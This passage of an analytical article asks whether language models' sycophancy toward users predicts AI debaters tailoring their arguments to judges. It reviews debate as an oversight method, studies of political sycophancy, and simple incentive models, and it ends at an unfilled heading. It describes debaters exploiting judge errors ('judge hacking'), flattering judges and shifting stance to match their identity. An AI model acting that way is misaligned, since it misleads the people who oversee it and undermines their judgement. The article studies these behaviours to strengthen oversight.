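# What user-directed sycophancy predicts about AI debaters tailoring to judges

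## AI debate, sycophancy, and what it would mean for one to predict the other

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two models argue about a question before a judge, which can be a person or a weaker model, and the judge decides who wins. Researchers class debate under scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker supervisor can give accurate feedback to a stronger system.

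*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that when users disclose their political opinions or identity, language models shift their answers toward them. This tendency, called sycophancy, matters for AI debate because a model debater wins by persuading the judge, and so gains by pleasing the judge. But a model that flatters its users may not flatter its judges, because a debate differs from a chat in ways that could suppress the tendency or change its form.

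### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described a game in which two models receive a question and each states an answer. The models then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one model's gain is the other's loss), so each model maximises its own chance of winning. Most later experiments give the two models opposite answers, but the original rules allow both to give the same one, which Irving and colleagues consider a strength because neither model has to defend a falsehood.

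Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer and puts him ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration in advance, but can follow this one line of argument to a point simple enough to decide.

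Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, Irving and colleagues hope that training will reach a Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone) where both models tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as an empirical question. Their theoretical support is an analogy with complexity theory, where, given optimal play, a judge who can check only quick, simple steps can solve any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. The proof assumes that the judge makes no errors.

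Irving and colleagues' one experiment used a judge that made errors. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and revealed a few of its pixels to an image classifier that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the liar's successes clustered on the digits 8 and 9, because this classifier would readily accept a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this pattern to a restriction on which pixels the debaters could reveal. It is still a clear, small case of judge exploitation, in which a debater wins through a systematic error of the judge rather than the merits of its case. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this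 failure "judge hacking" in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

### What the proposal concedes about judges

Irving and colleagues raise the problem of biased judges. Suppose Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob may have a sound refutation, but a debate follows only one path of argument, and Bob's path may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion rather than by whether it is valid. Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies, including majority votes of several judges, more weight for people who judge well, training, and tracking which questions people cannot judge with confidence. They also expect skilled debaters to try to influence the judge's belief bias, which would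 help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and do harm otherwise.

They claim less about questions of value. They write that a reader could accept that debate works for telling a cat from a dog and still doubt that it works for moral questions, and they leave open whether argument can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. Their list of future work includes an experiment with biased judges and moral questions.

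*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) develops the worry into a rough model in which debate acts as an amplifier. Debate could make a judge's verdicts less biased if the judge corrects biases once they are pointed out, but worse if the judge gladly accepts whatever reinforces them. In the second case, a debater's best strategy might be thoroughly dishonest. The model implies that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it. The essay presents this threshold as an intuition, and it is unknown whether ordinary people are above it.

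### Sycophancy and its cues

User-directed sycophancy is a model's shift toward the views a user states, or presumably holds, beyond what the evidence warrants. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models analyse international conflicts, measures a narrower version of this. It varies the user's stated nationality while keeping the facts and the task the same, and counts a response as sycophantic if it becomes more favourable to the user's country.

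A model can learn about a user's views from an opinion cue, which states the person's view on the question outright, or from an identity cue, which describes who the person is. Fu and colleagues point out that with only an identity cue, the model has to infer from a stereotype what such a person would think before it can move toward that view. They found that a model's susceptibility to one kind of cue does not necessarily predict its susceptibility to the other, so a prediction about judges has to specify what the debaters know about them.

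The running example from here on is a debate over whether a state should require a background check for every private gun sale. The judge calls herself a conservative, which is an identity cue. She has not mentioned background checks, and a conservative may well support them, so a model that assumes she opposes them is guessing. If she added that such checks burden lawful owners for no benefit, she would be giving an opinion cue. In experiments, researchers usually supply this information by writing a judge persona, a description of the judge's character or beliefs, and giving it to the debaters or to a model acting as judge.

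### Who picks the position

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer to the judge without an opponent. In the common version, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes, the researchers assign the model the correct answer half of the time and a wrong one otherwise. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) intend this version to simulate a worst case of training on human feedback, where the person giving the feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for.

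The same choice exists in debate. A debater with an assigned side must defend it, whereas in an open debate one debater, the protagonist, chooses a position and the other must oppose it. Kenton and colleagues took finished debates with assigned sides and labelled as protagonist whichever debater was defending the answer that the model gives to a direct question. That choice does not depend on the judge's view, so their open debates do not test whether debaters pick the judge's side.

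Consultancy also connects chat to debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge. Ordinary chat is closest to open consultancy, since the model chooses its own answer.

### Side choice and argument-level tailoring

Tailoring is any change a debater makes because of who the judge is. It can affect which position the debater defends or how the debater defends it.

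Side choice is a form of tailoring in which a model defends the position it thinks the judge favours. For example, a model might favour background checks when no judge is mentioned, but choose to argue against them in an open debate after learning that the judge is a conservative.

Suppose researchers assign the same model to argue for the checks. It can no longer switch sides, but it can still change how it argues. Before a progressive judge, it might begin with public health and the number of deaths. Before the conservative, it begins with a sheriff who wants to keep guns away from felons, and says the checks protect law-abiding owners. It leaves out that enforcement may require a record of sales, which this judge would probably dislike, and it sounds more certain than the studies allow because she sounds certain. This is argument-level tailoring, a change in the reasons, values, facts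 or tone used to defend a fixed position.

Research on chat offers some terms for describing these changes. Fu and colleagues flag responses for loaded framing, for omitting one side's facts, for treating one position as the only defensible one, and for moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists omission as a form of sycophancy, along with "certainty matching", where a model adjusts its confidence to match the user's. These categories need care in a debate, because an advocate leaves out inconvenient facts whoever the judge is. An omission suggests tailoring only if the debater makes it before one judge and not before another.

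Tailoring an explanation to the judge may help her decide well, as when a debater picks an example she will understand. It becomes a fault when it changes her verdict for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case.

| Setting | Who picks the position | Opponent | Tailoring open to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The model | No | Side choice and argument-level |
| Open consultancy | The consultant | No | Side choice and argument-level |
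| Consultancy | The researchers | No | Argument-level only |
| The 2018 debate game | Each debater | Yes | Side choice and argument-level |
| Open debate | The protagonist | Yes | Both for the protagonist, argument-level for the opponent |
| Debate with assigned sides | The researchers | Yes | Argument-level only |

### From a chat user to a debate judge

Three differences separate the user from the judge, and a prediction has to survive all of them.

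A user who asks for help may want agreement, and a model can easily treat agreement as help. A debate judge requests nothing for herself and is instructed to reward truth and usefulness, so some of the conversational signals that prompt a model to defer may be missing. But her verdict is the debater's entire reward, so anything that pleases her into a favourable verdict is rewarded directly. To tailor its arguments to her, the debater also needs some information about her. In the 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' beliefs but did not disclose them to the debaters, which rules out tailoring to the individual judge, though a debater could still appeal to what most people believe.

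Because of this difference, the prediction has to cover two possibilities. A model might carry sycophancy over from its training as a chat assistant and show it as soon as it is prompted to debate. Training on judges' verdicts might also teach tailoring to a model that had never flattered a user. Chat experiments bear directly on the first possibility but only loosely on the second. The second matters most for the 2018 proposal, because Irving and colleagues were describing the end point of training. Kenton and colleagues, who only prompted their models, note the same limitation in their own results.

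Studies of political sycophancy mostly measure how far a model's stance moves. Fu and colleagues, for instance, score each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right) and subtract the score the model receives when it knows nothing about the user. If a debater is assigned to defend background checks, that difference should stay near zero whoever is judging, because the assignment fixes the stance. A large shift in chat is therefore reasonable evidence about which side a model will choose in an open debate, but much weaker evidence about debates with assigned sides, where tailoring would have to show up in the arguments.

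Finally, a debater faces an opponent who can answer back, whereas no one in a chat points out what the model left out to keep the user comfortable. In the gun debate, the opponent can bring up the record of sales and has every reason to. Irving and colleagues want the judge to punish misleading statements once the opponent exposes them, which ought to make pandering risky. But exposure only works if the judge accepts it. An opponent can easily tell a conservative judge about a hidden registry, but will find it harder to convince her that a favourite argument of her own side is wrong, because of the belief bias that Irving and colleagues worried about in 2018. Competition might remove the benefit of flattery, but the opponent wants her vote too, so it might instead lead both debaters to flatter her.

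### Questions without a checkable answer

When a question has a known answer, researchers can count how often the judge gets it right, and a debater who wins with the wrong answer has plainly misled her. Researchers cannot do this with the gun question. Parts of it are factual, such as how often criminals buy their guns privately, and the judge needs some facts she can check. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a coin flip that the judge never sees, which cannot be usefully debated. But the verdict also depends on how she weighs liberty against safety, which no fact settles. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on subjective and moral questions and accepted that they could not compute the judge's accuracy.

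The central claim about lying also becomes harder to state, because if neither position is false, it is not obvious which debater is lying. Carro and colleagues answer that a lie requires the speaker to disbelieve the claim, so they count a debater as lying when it defends a position against its own prior belief. This keeps the central claim testable, but it requires a way to establish what a model believes, and they describe their own method for that as relatively weak. It also changes what it would mean for the honest debater to win, since a debater can be sincere and mistaken.

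The definition of sycophancy has a similar difficulty, because "beyond what the evidence warrants" assumes some idea of what the evidence does warrant. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a hiring experiment that suggests a partial solution. Researchers sent about 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. Nobody knew which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it. A similar test for debate would keep the question and the evidence fixed, change only the description of the judge, and compare what the debaters do. A conservative and a progressive may reasonably reach different verdicts after reading the same transcript, so disagreement between judges is weak evidence of tailoring. A debater is tailoring if it gives the two judges different facts or argues for different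 sides, but showing that either judge decided worse as a result takes further evidence.

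## Experiments on how models respond to a user's views and identity

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, tested sycophancy by placing an invented user biography before a multiple-choice question and counting how often the model chose the answer that matched the biography. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), which reuses the test, traces its questions to separate surveys of philosophers and language-technology researchers, and to the political typology quiz of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Ranaldi and Pucci (2023), in *When Large Language Models contradict humans?*, count 17 topics and 58 invented identities in the test's political part.

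According to *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), Perez and colleagues found that among models of up to 52 billion parameters, the larger ones repeated the user's view more often. They also found that preference training, which is further training on people's choices between responses, did not reduce the tendency and sometimes increased it.

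Wei and colleagues ran the same questions on PaLM, a family of Google models. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters increased the rate of matching answers by 19.8%, and going to 540 billion added another 10%. Training the smallest model to follow instructions increased its rate by 26%. When the researchers deleted the user's opinion from the prompts, the models no longer favoured the answers that would have matched it, so the agreement came from the biography and not from an existing bias in the models.

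Wei and colleagues also tested plainly false claims, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected these almost every time. When the prompt introduced the user as a mathematics professor who agreed with the claim, the models tended to agree too. A model can evidently follow a user on claims it would otherwise reject, so AI debaters may tailor even their factual claims to a judge. In preliminary tests, however, the researchers saw little sycophancy in ChatGPT and Bard, two commercial assistants of the time.

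More recent models still match the user's biography very often. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the questions on three families of open models at each stage of training. On a question with two possible answers, a model that ignored the user would match about half the time. Models trained only to continue text matched the user 71–72% of the time, and the finished versions did so 92–94% of the time. Preference training played a secondary part in this increase.

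The 71% is informative because nobody had yet rewarded those early models for pleasing anyone. They may have learned only that a text which opens with a conservative introducing himself tends to stay conservative. In *Language Model Behavior*, Chang and Bergen (2023) survey similar results from models without assistant training and conclude that models generally mimic the political leanings implied by their input. If that is part of the explanation, a description of the judge could shift a debater toward her views even before the debater is rewarded for pleasing her.

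Perez and colleagues put the user's background and beliefs in the same passage, so we can't tell from a matching answer whether the model responded to who the user is or to what the user thinks, a distinction that matters for judges.

### Separating identity from opinion

Fu and colleagues tested the two cues separately. They began with 450 policy dilemmas, 15 in each of 30 areas, from the minimum wage to nuclear policy. For each dilemma, GPT-4.1 wrote a short factual description of an event, with evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, and then low-wage workers earn 20% more an hour and 12% of small businesses move some operations to neighbouring areas.

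Thirteen models then gave an opinion on each event in at most 200 words under four conditions: with no information about the user, with an identity cue, with an opinion cue, and with both cues. The event stayed the same across conditions, so any change in a model's stance on the scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right) should come from the cue.

The identity cue placed the user in one of nine political types that Pew defined in 2021, from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. The opinion cue was a first-person passage that argued for one side, with no details about its author. In the right-leaning passage on the minimum wage, for example, the speaker calls the departing businesses a "glaring warning sign" and asks whether the increase was worth the cost.

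All 13 models moved toward the politics of the identity cue, although the user had expressed no view on the event. Two Chinese models, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7, moved the most, by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. Six models moved less for Faith and Flag Conservatives than for the more moderate Committed Conservatives. Fu and colleagues read the responses and found that these models had switched to a more detached, analytical tone for Faith and Flag Conservatives.

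The cue that Fu and colleagues call a label includes a description of the group. For Faith and Flag Conservatives, it gives their typical age, religion and party, and their strong preference for military strength over diplomacy. Military spending is one of the 30 areas, so on some questions the models had little left to guess. A debater who knows only that the judge is a conservative has less information, and might tailor its arguments less.

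Most models also moved toward a stated opinion, but different models moved furthest. Fu and colleagues measured susceptibility as the gap between a model's shift for right-leaning cues and its shift for left-leaning cues. A negative gap means the model moved away from the user.

| Model | Gap with an identity cue | Gap with an opinion cue |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
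| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across the 13 models, the Spearman correlation between the two gaps was −0.76. This statistic compares rankings and runs from −1 (reversed order) to +1 (the same order), so models that ranked high for identity tended to rank low for opinion. The sample is small, and Fu and colleagues warn against relying on the exact order. Still, a test that used only stated opinions would have rated Kimi-K2.5 as fairly robust, even though it was among the models most susceptible to identity.

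Kimi-K2.5 argued the left-leaning side to users who had just argued the right-leaning one, and vice versa. It may have been balancing the user's one-sided passage. An identity cue contains no argument to balance, which would explain why the same model adapted to it so readily, but this is only a guess. Models that moved toward the user's passage may have been responding to its reasoning and choice of evidence as well as to the user's wishes, so the opinion effect does not measure sycophancy alone.

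When the prompt contained both cues, the models shifted less than the sum of their shifts for each cue alone. The average combined shift, ignoring direction, was between 3.8 and 7.1 points depending on the model, while the separate shifts summed to between 6.6 and 10.5 points. The combined shift was close to the larger of the two separate shifts, so adding the other cue had little effect. The limits of the scale may explain some of the shortfall in the models that shifted most, but the averages are well inside those limits.

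When a user's identity conflicted with the position they argued for, models sometimes followed the identity. If a Committed Conservative argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. The equivalent in the gun debate would be a debater who argues against background checks to please a judge who calls herself a conservative, even though she says she supports the checks.

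These conflict cases are the weakest part of the evidence. The models that scored the responses agreed with one another less when both cues were present. Some passages also fail to express the intended opinion. One is supposed to show a user from the Outsider Left taking the right-leaning side on parental leave, but it ends by calling for paid leave to become a right, so a model would be correct to read it as left-leaning.

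Fu and colleagues also recorded how the responses were biased. Without any cue, 18% of responses treated one position as the only defensible one, which they call structural bias. An opinion cue raised this to 38%, an identity cue to 30%, and both together to 49%. The share of responses that left out one side's facts rose from 9% to 28% with an opinion cue and to 20% with an identity cue. They conclude that sycophancy toward an identity is harder to notice, because the stance shifts while the response still looks fairly balanced.

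The difference between 30% and 38% is one of degree, however, and the models varied widely around these averages. On economic questions, an identity cue raised structural bias in Gemma-4-31B from 16% to 63%. The same kind of cue lowered it in Llama-3.3-70B from 27% to 18% on diplomacy.

### What an assigned persona changes

A debater often has to defend a position that somebody else chose. Of these experiments, Fu and colleagues' role-play condition comes closest to that situation. They gave five of the models a political character of their own through the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). The character was an Outsider Left, a Faith and Flag Conservative or a Stressed Sideliner, Pew's name for a group in the centre. The models then responded to users who gave the same combinations of cues as before.

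The assigned persona explained between 11% and 25% of the variance in a model's starting position, but at most 1.3% of the variance in how far a user's cues moved the model from that position. A model playing a conservative started further to the right, and on average its users moved it about as far as they would have without the persona.

The 1.3% figure measures the size of the shift but not its direction, so on its own it would also fit a persona that made the model shift away from users it disagreed with. The analysis of raw stances makes this unlikely. If a persona reversed the effect of the user's identity, the particular pairing of persona and user would explain a good deal of the variance, but it explained at most 4.2%.

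Fu and colleagues' result suggests that holding a position and yielding to a listener are largely separate, so assigning a debater a position may not protect against sycophancy. If debaters follow the same pattern, a model assigned to defend background checks will stay on that side before a conservative judge but make a milder case than it would before a progressive one.

The comparison is limited because Fu and colleagues' models had no stake in the user's reaction. A model can play a persona with given beliefs and still concede a point to the user without penalty. A debater that concedes a point may lose, so the instruction to win could produce firmer resistance than a persona does. It could also produce more tailoring, since tailoring might help the debater win.

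### What a model needs to know about the person

Most people reveal less about themselves than a Pew profile does. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested which parts of a biography affect a model's responses. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues wrote 2,700 user profiles that varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education, and followed each with questions from national election surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

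All eight models in this part of the analysis changed their answers depending on the user's stated ideology. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects, even though these traits are related to political views in the population. So calling a judge "conservative" in a persona is likely to matter far more than stating the judge's age or education.

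The wording of a question can also work as a cue. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models the same policy question in each side's vocabulary, for example with "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed commercial models. Gun control was among the topics with the largest effects. To know how a debater responds to the judge, researchers have to keep the wording of the debate question fixed.

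*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied real users whose politics the model had to infer. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a language model, averaging 90 queries each. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then explained a possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as abortion, immigration and taxes. For every topic, one explanation drew on the student's conversation history and another did not. The student saw both in random order and rated on a four-point scale how closely each reflected their own political views.

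Access to the history made no significant difference by itself; the effect depended on whether the model could infer the student's politics from it. Jain and colleagues had each model describe the student's political views, and the student rated the description. GPT-4.1 Mini gave a reasonably accurate description for 71% of students, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. When a student rated the description very accurate, the explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when the model had declined to guess.

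The researchers did not control how much each student revealed, so this is an association. The same students also supplied both ratings, so a student who was generous about one may have been generous about the other. But the pattern makes sense, since a model cannot adopt views it has not identified. It also fits Fu and colleagues' results, where the prompt supplied the user's politics and every model moved.

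Jain and colleagues found a different pattern for flattery in personal advice. They adapted ten stories from an online forum where readers had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong, and counted how often a model failed to suggest any fault. A short profile summarising the student's past conversations raised this rate by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, while the full conversations raised it by only 12% and 2%. Neither changed GPT-5.1's rate significantly. Even conversations unrelated to the student raised the rate by 15% in Llama 4 Scout, so some of the apparent response to the user may come from having a long text in the prompt.

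A judge persona resembles the short profile more than the full conversations, so it might have a stronger effect than the same facts scattered through a long exchange. However, the profile came with an instruction to personalise the response, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction caused much of the profile's effect.

### Doubts about the measurements

The same suspicion applies to Fu and colleagues' experiment. Their prompt told the model that it was "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below", and then told it not to mention that background. A model could reasonably take this as a request to tailor discreetly. In a small control, the researchers moved the identity description from the system prompt to the user's message and still found an effect. The description's location therefore wasn't responsible, but the model could still have read the instructions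 as a request to tailor.

This objection has some force against claims about ordinary chat, but less against a prediction about debaters. A prompt that describes the judge and instructs the model to persuade her encourages tailoring more strongly than anything in Fu and colleagues' experiment, and in a debate that encouragement is part of the situation being studied.

A separate problem is that language models produced the stance scores. Three models scored every response, and two of them were among the 13 models tested. On a sample of 100 responses, their average score correlated at 0.63 with ratings by human volunteers. Fu and colleagues drew this sample from the condition with both cues, where the scoring models disagreed most, so agreement with human ratings may be higher in the other conditions. A correlation of 0.63 is high enough to trust the general direction of the shifts, but any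 single score could be far off.

The scores may exaggerate how strongly the responses lean. Fu and colleagues print a response by Llama-3.3-70B that calls stricter air-quality rules "well-intentioned", raises concerns about their burden on small businesses, and proposes a balanced approach with support for the firms affected. The scoring models gave it +8.5, in a band reserved for responses that explicitly prioritise right-leaning values. Many readers would call it mildly right-leaning at most. If the scoring models often scored responses this way, the nine-point swings overstate how different the responses would look to a person.

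The direction of the identity effect does not depend on these scores. In their tests with user biographies, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used multiple-choice answers, which need no interpretation, and found the same movement toward the user's stated ideology. By rough arithmetic, their gaps between liberal and conservative users cover 15% to 37% of the available scale, while Fu and colleagues' identity gaps cover 20% to 79%. The two studies used different models and user descriptions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is another reason to treat the larger numbers carefully.

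Fu and colleagues' dilemmas and identities are also specific to US politics, and their nine types date from 2021, before some groups of voters realigned. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, the effects of wording differed little between the three countries, which partly answers this objection. However, all three are English-speaking democracies, so it is unclear whether models respond the same way to a user in a country where politics does not divide neatly into left and right.

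Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophancy, although the word means seeking someone's approval. They add that tests with invented personas may confuse sycophancy with personalisation, and that researchers who do not measure human perception should use a more neutral term, such as "response alignment". A user who asks for a policy explanation may welcome one that starts from her own concerns, and might not see it as flattery.

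Jain and colleagues partly answer this complaint, because real users rated the responses. But the students rated how closely the political explanations matched their views, and did not say whether they liked the closer matches better or found them obsequious. This gap matters more for judges than for users, because a debater benefits from tailoring only if it wins votes, and a shift toward someone's views does not show that the person rewards it. Some people may reward it. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people often preferred a well-written sycophantic response. A judge instructed to reward the truth might react differently.

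### Predictions for debaters

These experiments support several predictions about models that researchers prompt to debate but don't train on judges' verdicts. The best-supported prediction is about which side a model chooses to argue. In an open debate, a protagonist who learns that the judge is conservative should argue against background checks more often than the same model does when it knows nothing about the judge. If the description gives only her age, race or education, the protagonist's choice should hardly change. If the protagonist knows her only through things she has written, its choice should move toward her actual views to the extent that it can infer them.

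How a debater responds to a judge's identity should be a poor predictor of how it responds to her opinions. Llama-3.3-70B should change sides more readily when the judge gives her opinion of background checks than when she only calls herself a conservative. Kimi-K2.5 should do the opposite, and may even choose the side she has argued against. That choice would be hard to explain as an attempt to win her vote, so Kimi-K2.5 would be a useful test of whether debaters carry over their behavior from chat or respond to the incentives of the debate.

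Telling the debater both the judge's identity and her stated view should have little more effect than telling it only the more influential of the two. When they conflict, some debaters should follow the stereotype and argue against checks before a conservative who has said she supports them. A debater working out how to persuade this particular judge would have no reason to do that. This prediction is less certain than the others because of the problems with the conflicting passages.

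Tailoring to an identity should also be hard to spot in a single debate. Fu and colleagues' flags rose less for a user's identity than for a user's opinion, even in chat, where a one-sided response is easier to notice than in a debate.

When debaters are assigned sides, the prediction is based mainly on the role-play condition. A model assigned to defend background checks should still defend them before the conservative judge, but concede more to the other side than it would before a progressive one. For example, it might accept that the checks burden lawful owners and argue only that the burden is small. If the model defended the checks just as firmly before both judges and changed only its examples, the effect that Fu and colleagues measured in chat would not have carried over to debate.

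## Incentive models with one adviser and with two opposed debaters

Those predictions concern habits a model brings from chat into a debate. Training on verdicts would reward tailoring only if tailoring wins more debates, which depends on the judge, the opponent and the rules.

### A simple model of the verdict

The model below is an illustration, and none of its numbers comes from an experiment. Debater A argues against background checks, the side that the conservative judge presumably favours, and debater B argues for them. The judge's chance of picking A follows from this equation:

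logit P(judge picks A) = b + e + tA − tB

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a score of 0 means an even chance, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. The term b is the judge's lean toward A before the debate, e is the net evidence for A that comes out in the debate, and tA and tB are what each debater gains by tailoring its arguments to her. In every example here b is 0.8, so a judge who decided without hearing the debate would pick A 69% of the time.

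Her lean could come from prejudice, from things she has read, or from how she weighs liberty against safety, and the model treats all of these alike. The terms tA and tB cover only tailoring that sways her for reasons unrelated to the merits. Tailoring that helps her understand the evidence belongs in e.

### One adviser

Suppose there is no opponent and the adviser can argue for either side, as in open consultancy, and that it can produce an argument worth 1.0 for whichever side it takes. Siding with the judge gives it a score of 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 and an 86% chance of winning, while arguing against her gives it a score of −0.8 + 1.0 = 0.2 and a 55% chance. An adviser that cares only about winning will therefore side with her whichever way the evidence points, because its score doesn't depend on the evidence.

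This result depends on the adviser being able to argue equally well for both sides. If the evidence limits what it can plausibly say, a large enough difference in strength between the two cases will change its choice. Arguing against the judge turns an advantage of 0.8 into a disadvantage of 0.8, so the case against her view has to be stronger by more than 1.6. Suppose the evidence favours background checks, so that the argument for them is worth 2.0 while the argument against them is still worth 1.0. The adviser wins 77% of the time if it defends the checks and 86% of the time if it opposes them, so it still sides with the judge.

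Researchers can prevent this by assigning the consultant a side, as in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), but the consultant can still tailor its arguments to the judge, with no opponent to challenge them.

The economics paper *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models workers whose pay depends on a supervisor's subjective evaluation, and shows that they have an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion. *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about the paper, explains the mechanism. A boss has a rough estimate of a quantity she wants to know, and an employee could work out a better one. But the boss will never learn the true value, so she has to pay him according to how close his estimate comes to hers. He can then earn more by finding out what she thinks and reporting it, which tells her nothing new about the quantity.

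The boss in this theory wants the truth and does not enjoy flattery. She rewards agreement only because she has no better standard than her own opinion for judging advice. A debate judge is in a similar position when a question has no checkable answer. If the theory applies to debate judges, choosing ones who dislike flattery will not be enough to stop debaters from flattering them.

According to *Why Yes Men*, the boss's best defence is to hide her opinion for as long as possible. The same defence works in the illustration. Suppose the adviser knows that the judge leans by 0.8 but not in which direction. With arguments worth 2.0 for the checks and 1.0 against them, the adviser wins 86% of the time on average by defending the checks and 70% by opposing them, so it follows the evidence. Carro and colleagues gained this advantage in 2026 by not disclosing their judges' beliefs to the debaters.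 But the defence weakens if most judges lean the same way, since the adviser can then guess the direction. It also doesn't remove the lean, which still affects the verdict.

The post also objects that real bosses with yes men usually make their opinions plain, contrary to what Prendergast's theory predicts. This is a fair objection to the theory as an account of office life, but it matters less for debate, where researchers decide what the debaters know about the judge.

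Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, challenge the theory more directly by showing that a well-designed contract can induce the worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. Whether subjective evaluation leads to conformity therefore depends partly on how the evaluation determines pay. The standard debate reward is cruder, because a debater either wins or loses. A more elaborate reward might discourage flattery, but their result concerns employment contracts and does not provide such a reward for debate.

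### Two debaters with assigned sides

The two-debater model adds an opponent, and researchers assign the sides. The evidence still favours background checks by the same margin, so e is −1.0. If neither debater tailors, the score is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 and A wins 45% of the time. A judge with no lean would pick A only 27% of the time. The judge's lean therefore has a large effect even without tailoring, although B, who has the better evidence, is still slightly more likely to win.

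Suppose each debater can gain 0.4 by tailoring its arguments. A's chance of winning then depends on what both of them do:

| | B does not tailor | B tailors |
|---|---|---|
| A does not tailor | 45% | 35% |
| A tailors | 55% | 45% |

Whatever B does, A's chance of winning is ten points higher if it tailors its case to the judge, and B gains just as much from tailoring. So both tailor, and A wins 45% of the time, the same as if neither had. Having an opponent cancels the effect of tailoring on the verdict, but each debater still has an incentive to flatter the judge. Anyone who reads the transcript to learn about background checks therefore still gets two cases written to please a conservative.

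The two debaters' gains from tailoring cancel only if they are equal, and there is no general reason why they should be. If A gains 0.6 and B gains 0.2, the score rises to 0.2 and A wins 55% of the time. Tailoring has then reversed the likely verdict in favor of the side with the weaker evidence.

Either debater could gain more from tailoring, and only experiments can establish which one does. A, the debater on the judge's side, has more material she will like, but A's position already appeals to her, so there may be little left to add. B might gain a lot by presenting background checks as a way to support the police. If B gains 0.6 and A gains 0.2, A's chance falls to 35%, and tailoring has moved the verdict toward the evidence.

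Equal gains from tailoring can also do harm if the tailoring displaces evidence. Debates have length limits, so a paragraph about a sheriff takes the place of a paragraph about crime data. Suppose both debaters gain 0.4, but the weight of the evidence that reaches the judge falls by half, to −0.5. The gains cancel, so the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and A wins 57% of the time. The judge's lean is as strong as before, but less evidence counters it.

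Now suppose the opponent can punish tailoring by pointing it out, which lowers the other debater's payoff by 0.7. A debater who would gain 0.4 by tailoring ends up 0.3 worse off, and one who would gain 0.6 ends up 0.1 worse off. Neither tailors, and A wins 45% of the time, based on an honest exchange and the judge's own lean. Irving and colleagues hoped debate would work this way, with exposure leaving dishonest debaters worse off.

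The result that exposure deters tailoring requires more of the opponent and the judge than the other results do. The opponent has to notice the tailoring and lose nothing by mentioning it, and the judge has to hold it against the debater who did it. Exposure has to succeed in about 58% of debates to deter a debater who would gain 0.4 from tailoring, and in about 86% to deter one who would gain 0.6.

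Those rates could be hard to reach. An opponent sees only the arguments made to this judge and cannot check what the other debater would have told another one. Telling a judge that the other side is flattering her also implies that she is open to flattery, which she may resent. The persuasion experiments bear on whether people punish tailoring when someone exposes it.

### Protocols that let a debater choose

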